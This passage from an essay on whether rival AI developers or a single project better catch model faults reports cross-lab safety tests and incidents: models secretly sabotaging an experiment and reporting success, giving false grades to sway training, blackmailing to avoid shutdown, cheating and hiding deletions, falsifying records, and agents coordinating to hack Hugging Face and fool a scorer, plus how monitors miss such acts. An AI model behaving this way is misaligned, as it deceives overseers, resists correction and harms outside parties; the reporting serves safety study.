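Later work suggests that a different base model greatly weakens the effect but doesn't always block it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students and counted a transfer when a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. For models in the Pythia family, and in the last row a model from another family, they found:

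| How teacher and student differ | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal, where there was a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Order of the training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Random starting values | 16% | 2 points |
| Both of these | 19% | 1 point |
| Size | 18% | 2 points |
| Architecture | 14% | 3 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait like loving owls corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and the numbers carry traces of that direction. Those traces correspond to the same trait in a copy of the model, but mostly to something else in a different model.

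Preferences pass between different models more easily when the training material carries more information. When Tang and colleagues let student models learn from the teacher model's full list of probabilities for each next word, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Rivals can rarely see those probabilities for each other's best models, but teams inside one project could. Ordinary prose can also carry a preference between model families, even after filtering, though Feng and colleagues report that readers can often find faint traces of the preference in the text.

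The training method matters too. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could change the whole model, and 87% of the time when it could change only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that the effect comes from such adapters, but Tang and colleagues also produced it without them.

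This evidence counts against designs in which many companies adapt one shared base model, as in Tom Davidson's narrow project. If one company's version picked up a hidden trait and others trained on its output, the shared base would make it easiest for the trait to spread. Rivals are protected here because each does its own pre-training, so two separately pre-trained models with the same owner would have much the same protection. However, these experiments used harmless preferences, and Tang and colleagues worked mostly with very small models, so the experiments don't show how easily a habit of deceiving monitors would spread between companies.

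### Wrong answers and hidden aims

Most of this evidence concerns wrong answers to questions with known solutions, so it doesn't show whether two companies' models would develop the same hidden aim. Two models might both fail a chemistry question because the textbooks are unclear, yet only one might try to avoid monitoring. Two models might also give different answers in chemistry but both tend to cheat, because both companies rewarded passing tests. Gray Swan, a security company, has found large differences in how often different developers' models cheat, so models with similar test scores may still behave differently.

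Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, came closer to the job of a rival checker. They asked how often two models both accept the same false claim, since agreement between them would then hide the error. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

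Among 15 open-weight models, pairing two from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation between their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal activity. Joint mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. If each accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but having each model accept only 15% reduces them to 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same company may therefore be more useful than a less accurate one from a rival.

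Gorbett and colleagues compared models' answers with what software could read from their internal activity. The internal readings were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated across models as those of the answers. A rival that studies its models' internals may catch more faults because its method is better, but a single project could adopt the same method.

### Buying diversity inside one project

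If separate companies produce only modest differences, a single project might be able to create those differences on purpose. Knight and Leveson recommended something like this for software. They pointed out that hardware designers look for ways their designs could fail together and change the designs, rather than trusting separate teams to produce different ones by chance. A project could forbid its second team to use the first team's training data, graders or monitoring software. Rival companies have no such plan, so they differ only where their secrets and preferences happen to differ.

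The project could also measure whether its models really differed. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed pairs of answers together, much as a computer zips files. If two models' answers compress well together, the models probably produce them in similar ways. From 38 models, they picked groups of five that differed most on this measure. When these groups answered by majority vote, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is useful but not large, and a world with one developer might not have 38 models to choose from.

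Comparing different models can also reveal each one's peculiarities. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the internal activity of differently built models without specifying in advance what to look for. It found a feature in a Qwen model that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in a Llama model for American exceptionalism. The method requires access to the internals of both models. A single project would have that access for all its models, while rivals would have to give it to each other or to an inspector they both trusted. The method finds only what one model has and the other lacks, so it would miss a fault they shared.

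The main obstacle is cost. Shape of Code notes that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one. AI has made programs much cheaper to write, so a project could afford several independent sets of monitoring software, but it would still have to pay for each pre-training run in full. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading run in 2026 would cost $1.1 billion, so three differently built models would cost about $3.3 billion. By training several models of ordinary size instead of one very large one, Will MacAskill's project could afford this, but it would give up some of its lead and take on the risks of having several models.

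The managers would have to keep paying for the second model even when it looked like waste. If one team found a better training method, the other teams would want to use it too, and after a few years the project might have three models with nearly the same faults. Competing companies also copy each other, but a company that wants to train a different kind of model doesn't need its rivals' permission.

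## Whether rivals expose each other's failures

Differences between companies help catch a fault only if one company tests another's model and publishes the result. Competitors do this more often than one might expect. But most of the faults they have found are fairly common in public models, whereas a dangerous hidden aim might appear rarely, or only in a model that the public never sees.

### The exchange of August 2025

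In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI still used Claude through Anthropic's public API, much as a customer would.

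OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions:** The Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at keeping to a developer's rules when a user tried to talk them out of it.
- **Jailbreaks:** These are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Claude resisted them less well than o3 and the smaller o4-mini.
- **Invented facts:** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more of them but also made more things up.
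- **Scheming:** OpenAI put each model through 13 simulated jobs, 100 times each, to see whether it would misbehave and then lie about it. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse.

One of the scheming tests gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether it would claim to have finished. OpenAI had designed most of these tests to catch its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

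OpenAI's most useful discovery was that o3 was usually explicit in its chain of thought when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even while it misled people. A monitor that looks for such words would therefore be more likely to miss Opus 4's deception. Anthropic's engineers may have known this already, but it was still useful for outsiders to learn it.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models harder to jailbreak, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched its own research priorities, though it also welcomed some unfamiliar scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. The exchange therefore mostly confirmed known problems.

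It could also have missed a rare fault. If a model deletes log files in 3 of every 1,000 tasks, running a suitable test 100 times has only a 26% chance of catching it.

OpenAI expected better shared tools to make future rounds of testing easier. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought this kind of collaboration was becoming more important. Anthropic has since tested newer OpenAI models alongside its own.

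### Testing a rival without an exchange

A company doesn't need a formal exchange to test a model that its competitor sells. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in simulated companies where they could harm their employer. In one case, a Claude model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports consistent misaligned behaviour across the developers' models.

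The test partly supports the case for rivalry. Anthropic published faults in its competitors' models as well as its own, but it also found that the companies shared the problem. The test would therefore have given little help to a customer who wanted to switch to a developer whose models never behaved this way.

Anthropic also released Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents situations, plays the people and software in them, and watches what another model does. Anyone can use it on a model they have access to. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used Petri to simulate cybersecurity tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks, including some that went through software its targets relied on. It made such attacks more often than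 GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity to see what the model would attempt.

One company's tool helped a government find a fault in another company's model. Rivals may do more good by publishing tools than by running the tests themselves, because people will trust a government's finding more than a competitor's.

### Three tests, three different results

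In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for new failures in 14 models from six developers. The team included researchers from Anthropic and AISI. Three of their experiments are relevant here.

In the first, a model worked for a fictional AI project and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but the project's leader went ahead. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, secretly replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros. The training run finished normally but had no effect, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the change only when the leader questioned it directly.

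In the second, a company founder asked the model to help with records that showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers counted how often the model changed or created records in a way that could hide evidence.

In the third, the model had to grade another AI that had refused an order for ethical reasons. The correct grade was "non-compliant", but the instructions warned that this grade would be used to discourage similar refusals in future models. The researchers wanted to see whether the grader would give a false grade to prevent that.

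| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Tampered with records | Gave the wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 of 20 runs | 6 of 20 runs | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

The results suggest that models from different companies can misbehave in very different ways, even if they often give the same wrong answers to exam questions. When the researchers told Opus 4.8 that the opposite grade would be penalised, it graded only 3% of cases wrongly, which is good evidence that it was trying to influence training.

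This fault is especially worrying because developers use AI graders to train and monitor other models. If only Anthropic's models existed, its researchers might have wondered whether every AI would respond to those instructions the same way. Testing other companies' models showed that not all would. Those models also give Anthropic a choice of graders, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 to classify the results of the first two experiments.

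However, the team first noticed the false grades without a rival's model, while reading transcripts from a Claude grader. Rivals' models then helped them confirm and understand the fault. The team also saw the same pattern in Petri's auditor when they asked it to grade a transcript. If every company used Petri with the same auditor model, they might all miss the same faults.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the companies. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing only some of the models. The grading experiment used refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so a different choice of cases might have made another company's models look worse. Also, with only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved could still do so up to about 16% of the time (95% confidence interval).

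A company that wanted to embarrass a competitor could search harder for the competitor's faults than for its own. Anthropic's researchers published a result very unflattering to Claude, which makes their work more credible, but outsiders would still be wise to repeat it.

### Twenty models on one test

Independent testers can make fairer comparisons, provided there are several developers to compare. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 kinds of test, one of which measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

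Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but much too small to explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

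Such comparisons are one of the best practical arguments for having several developers. If the world's only frontier model cheated in half of its tests, its developer could plausibly claim that nobody knew how to do better. Google and xAI can't claim that now, because their models cheat so much more than Astra, and a regulator could expect them to explain why.

A single project could make some of these comparisons among its own models. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so rates can differ widely within one company. But a project that knew only its own models might settle for 8% without learning that 0.8% was possible.

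The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. No company is best at everything, so each could learn from the others.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is aligned. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI found that some reasoning models concluded they were being evaluated, which made their results harder to interpret.

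Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it tests. Faisal reports that it pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't mean the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes detailed data. But outsiders can't repeat its tests exactly, because it keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

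Another tester, AISI, checked five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks in a study published in July 2026. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The two testers can't confirm each other's exact figures, but both found cheating in models from more than one developer.

### What a rival can't see

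All these tests rely on a model's behaviour, and sometimes its reasoning. A rival rarely sees another company's training data, internal-only models or training runs that went wrong. A 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, suggests how much such access matters.

Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. It would give whatever answers it expected the grading software to score highly, even if they were worse for the user. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe where it didn't belong, because it had learned that recipes with chocolate scored higher. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

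Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and trying to provoke responses that would reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

A rival testing a public model is in roughly the same position as the fourth team. It may notice that the model adds unnecessary chocolate to a recipe but be unable to work out why. In the log-deletion example, it could show that the deletions happen but might never establish whether the cause was a bug or an attempt to avoid monitoring.

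We shouldn't rely too heavily on one failed team, which might have succeeded with more time or a better idea. The researchers had also used special training documents to plant the objective, so the training data probably contained clearer clues than it would for a fault that arose by accident. Still, the result makes sense, since the successful teams could use every method the fourth team had and several more.

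A competitor can study the internals of an open-weight model without permission, though it usually can't see the training data. For closed models, the developer decides what outsiders may see, and even a government may get more access to one developer's models than to another's. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

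This is a strong argument for a second team inside a single project, because the project could give that team everything the three successful teams had. No company is likely to give a competitor that much, so rivals are much better at noticing a fault than at confirming its cause, unless the companies also admit embedded evaluators, who could have similar access without a merger.

### Reasons to stay quiet

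A company that finds a fault in a competitor's model may gain customers by publishing it, but it may also invite retaliation. If OpenAI revealed an embarrassing fault in Claude on the day of a launch, Anthropic could wait for OpenAI's next launch and do the same. Both might then decide they are better off not publishing each other's faults.

A company can also make its models harder to test by withdrawing a rival's access. *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models shortly after the 2025 tests, in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the decision had nothing to do with the tests. Even if that is true, a competitor that depends on access to a closed model has some reason to soften its criticism of that model.

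Trade secrets discourage companies from being open about faults. A company may give away a useful testing method by explaining how it found a fault, or reveal how it trained its model by helping others investigate. In 2024 OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for not showing users its models' raw chain of thought. Seeing the chain of thought would help a rival look for deception, but it might also help the rival build a better model.

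The gain from exposing a rival's failures depends on whether customers care about them. In a LessWrong discussion with Tom Davidson, Aaron Scher said the popularity of models that lied, such as o3, had made him more doubtful that customers do. He had earlier compared safety with companies' environmental and social records, which seem to have a small effect on what people buy. He also pointed out that customers hadn't seemed to care when OpenAI's safety team disappeared.

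Davidson replied that customers don't personally benefit from a company's good environmental record, but would benefit from an AI that was on their side. This argument is convincing for faults that customers experience. A business choosing an agent to manage its files has good reason to prefer one that cheats in 0.8% of tests to one that cheats in 62.8%.

Scher answered that an advanced misaligned model probably wouldn't misbehave in everyday use, so customers would have little to complain about. One reply was that customers might still worry about a rare betrayal, especially if researchers had caught similar AIs carrying out well-made plans in the laboratory. If so, publishing such experiments could create demand for safer models, which would make it profitable to expose more failures. But customers would have to believe the experiments and be willing to give up some capability, and the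 popularity of models known to lie gives some reason to doubt that they would.

Despite these reasons for silence, companies have disclosed a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic published criticisms of each other, and Anthropic has published tests of at least five other developers' models. Nobody knows how many faults companies have found and kept to themselves, so they may be less open than this record suggests. Still, competitors sometimes disclose faults when no law requires it.

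### From a finding to a fix

Publishing a fault doesn't make anyone correct it. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5 was better than its earlier models at avoiding flattery and resisting misuse. But it had released GPT-5 in early August, before it published its report on the exchange, and it was already working on those problems. Anthropic's tests probably didn't prompt that work, though they may have encouraged OpenAI to continue it.

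The blackmail tests had a clearer effect at Anthropic, which ran them. Lynch and colleagues report that the company has since made substantial progress against misbehaviour in the original scenarios. Anthropic could retrain its own models as soon as its researchers found a problem, but could only publish its findings about other companies' models.

The grading experiment also produced a partial remedy that other companies could adopt, which is to define "non-compliant" more strictly. With the stricter definition, wrong grades from Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, fell from 86% to 7%. But the model then gave no usable grade in 76% of cases, mostly because it refused. A missing grade is safer than a false one because the developer knows there is a problem, but someone still has to do the grading.

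It is too early to know whether Gray Swan's tracker will change what companies do. Google and xAI have a commercial reason to reduce their cheating rates, and they can do so without admitting that they were careless before. They might also train their models to do well on this kind of test without making them more honest elsewhere. Gray Swan's private questions make that harder but not impossible.

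Timing matters too. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, when OpenAI could still have changed the model or held it back, though AISI could not force it to do either. In the 2025 exchange, both companies tested models the public was already using.

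## Who caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. No competitor could have tested it, and outsiders learned about it only because it broke into one of their systems.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could hack, and meant each to work alone on its own task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that some of the tasks were impossible and that agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack to try to learn more about the test. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI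 sells to the public, powered the rest.

### Six weeks of warnings

These dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Notice |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop | Notice, without acting |
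| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, rebuilds it and resumes testing | Act, in part |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out | Notice and act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agents they were | Disclose |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | Notice and act |
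| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find the link | Confirm |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were involved | Disclose |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models, then stops all training and use of the main one | Act |

OpenAI noticed the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack itself. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's records also contained the network name of an OpenAI server.

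Two people told Reuters, in a report carried by Calcalist in July, that OpenAI had realised its role only after Hugging Face's post. OpenAI later reported the same order of events. But the 19 July alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's internal systems, so OpenAI would probably have found the stolen keys even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. By the time it could have warned Hugging Face, the agents would already have had more than a week to explore the company's systems.

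Hugging Face's defences were also imperfect. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day.

### The monitoring that wasn't running

OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and about nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

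The agents wrote plenty that such a monitor could have flagged. One wrote that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, but that it still had a goal to reach. Others wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part.

OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack and improving its monitors, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to the right test but let the test continue.

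### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI brought in three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company instead of the planned two, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI invited them back twice, first after they raised questions about the records it had given them and then after they said the records were incomplete. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and ended with about 1,300, which they believe cover well over 95% of the relevant messages.

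OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The investigators could not examine the May warnings, how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. None of the seven questions covered the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, though that date was within the period.

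OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report points out. METR took no payment, but its team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

They needed those models because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. Sol was an awkward choice because it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had written an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying about its findings, but they couldn't rule it out.

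The investigators also couldn't question the main research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were all small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but not their conclusions.

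Even on these terms, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting answers they hadn't earned. They also concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, though OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, also says that many agents kept going after they had the answer. A model that breaks into another company to deceive its grader is more worrying than one that does so to copy the answers, and a developer would need different training to correct it.

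The public had waited five weeks for this information. In late July, executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for details (Fortune, 2026), and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's account more technical and noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

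### Anthropic searches its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure made Anthropic, one of its closest competitors, wonder whether its own models had done the same thing. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April.

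In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the tests. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public library of programs, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's own security removed it about an hour later. In another, a newer research model stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

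The search was quick but incomplete. The AI agents Anthropic used for it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR to inspect, before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then found a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, and lets employees share confidential information, which are much better terms than six days and seven questions.

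Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's. By September it had concluded that its models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the malicious-software case with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before, backing down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

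OpenAI may be right that reading the agents' reasoning would have exposed the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents wrote openly about hacking a real company. But this method may fail when the reasoning contains a plausible excuse. Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed a case in which Claude repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, because those claims convinced the monitor too. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen would have caught that case.

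Meta said in the following weeks that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and AISI reported a similar incident from its own tests of Mythos 5.

This looks like a correlated failure, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both ran capable models without their usual safeguards, in tests they weren't watching closely enough, so having two developers didn't lead to different precautions. Learning of OpenAI's failure did prompt Anthropic to check its own records, where it found within a day or so what it had missed since April. If OpenAI had shared what its staff saw in late May, Anthropic could have started looking about eight weeks earlier. A merged project would have had both companies' records from the start, but that wouldn't have helped much with break-ins nobody had noticed.

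### What Hugging Face's independence was worth

Hugging Face didn't need OpenAI's permission to search its own records or publish what it found. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Delangue's conclusion that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company depends on open models, so he could be expected to hold this view, but Hugging Face had just shown that an outsider could investigate and publish its findings.

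However, Hugging Face wasn't competing with OpenAI to build frontier models, and a single project could ban frontier training elsewhere without closing Hugging Face down. Its role therefore supports having independent companies with good defences, which could exist under any arrangement. Such companies are also an unreliable safeguard, as Anthropic's victims show. An agent that does little visible damage, or picks a target with weaker defences, may go unnoticed.

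Having several developers mattered more to the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to worry that OpenAI's model might give them false information about OpenAI's agents.

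If one project built all the frontier models, every investigator who needed a frontier model's help would have the same worry. With rival developers, investigators could at least ask to use a competitor's model. The company under investigation would have to let outsiders run that model on its confidential records, and OpenAI might well refuse.

### Would one project have told anyone?

OpenAI told the public about the link to Hugging Face a day after finding it. But by then the link would have been hard to keep quiet, since Hugging Face had already published its account and found an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI was less open about the warnings only it had. On 6 July it told the maker of the compromised software about a flaw that agents had exploited. The public first heard about the message board a month later, when OpenAI gave a talk at a security conference.

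Anthropic's case is better evidence that a company will disclose its own incidents, because none of the victims had complained. But OpenAI had already disclosed, which made Anthropic's admission less damaging, and Anthropic could present its own incidents as milder. Competition may encourage disclosure most when a company thinks it will look better than its rivals.

A single project would have no rival to look better than. If a government ran it, Hugging Face would have reported the attack to the government responsible for it, and officials might have asked the company to say nothing. They would still have had good reason to warn Hugging Face privately so that it could repair its systems. In an international project, the other member governments would also have wanted an explanation. We can't tell from this case whether any of them would have shared that explanation with the public, because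 Hugging Face had its own evidence and published first.

### Warnings that didn't travel

OpenAI's failure before the attack weakens the case that separate teams inside one project will catch each other's mistakes. One of its teams saw the message board in May, and responders found it again in June. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July compromise didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. They blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing two days later.

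Hastings-Woodhouse's design would let a designated employee halt a training run immediately. That power helps only if the employee recognises that something is seriously wrong, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test. An internal team would also need to know what other teams had seen, and someone would have to be responsible for combining their reports. OpenAI now says it will set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning, which teams must respond and who can stop a test.

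An embedded evaluator might have made the connection if she had seen both teams' reports and been able to ask why the agents were still running. But she might instead have been monitoring the customer products, as many of OpenAI's own safeguards were. The investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack, so their work can't show whether they would have recognised the signs beforehand.

### Was OpenAI hurrying?

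Some of what OpenAI did looks like racing. It let a test continue after a security alert, and it resumed testing two days after learning that agents had taken over an internal service. In late July it was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). A developer with no competitors could have waited to resume testing until it understood how the agents had been communicating.

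But OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention competitive pressure, and a company would have little reason to volunteer it. Its explanation is that the responders didn't appreciate what the agents were doing, which could happen in any large organisation. OpenAI left the monitors off the tests, perhaps to save computing power for other work or perhaps because staff trusted the barriers around the agents. Anthropic's trouble began with a misunderstanding between a company and its contractor, and a government project would have contractors too.

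Someone at OpenAI presumably knows why the on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June. If they were worried about delaying a release, the attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for merging developers or slowing them all down. If they thought the alert was just another case of agents cheating on a test, a single project under no time pressure might have made the same decision.

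## Whether one organisation can check itself: nuclear weapons, spaceflight and physics

Several OpenAI teams saw signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face, but none prevented it. A single AI project would have to rely on its own teams in the same way, so it helps to know how well other organisations have checked themselves. America's nuclear weapons laboratories and the physicists at CERN have checked themselves fairly well. NASA failed badly twice, and seven astronauts died each time.

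### Why pay two teams to do one job?

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government. Engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding spares, and he thought public agencies could do something similar. Merging two agencies to save money may therefore remove a safeguard.

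Scott Sagan was more doubtful in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which asked whether posting more guards at nuclear sites would make them safer. He gave three reasons why it might not: an extra guard might be a thief, each guard might leave it to the others to raise the alarm, and managers who felt safer might take bigger risks.

The second of these problems could cancel the whole benefit of a second team. Suppose one team working alone catches 60% of faults. Two such teams, working independently and with the same care, would catch 84% between them. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 37%, together they catch about 60%, the same as one careful team. An AI project's second team might likewise skim a model's logs because the first team had already read them.

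### Two bomb laboratories with one owner

Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the US government founded a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) adds that a second laboratory reduced the risk of groupthink and blind spots. Livermore deliberately tried different designs, and its first few failed. The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on their history, attributes their different approaches partly to an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

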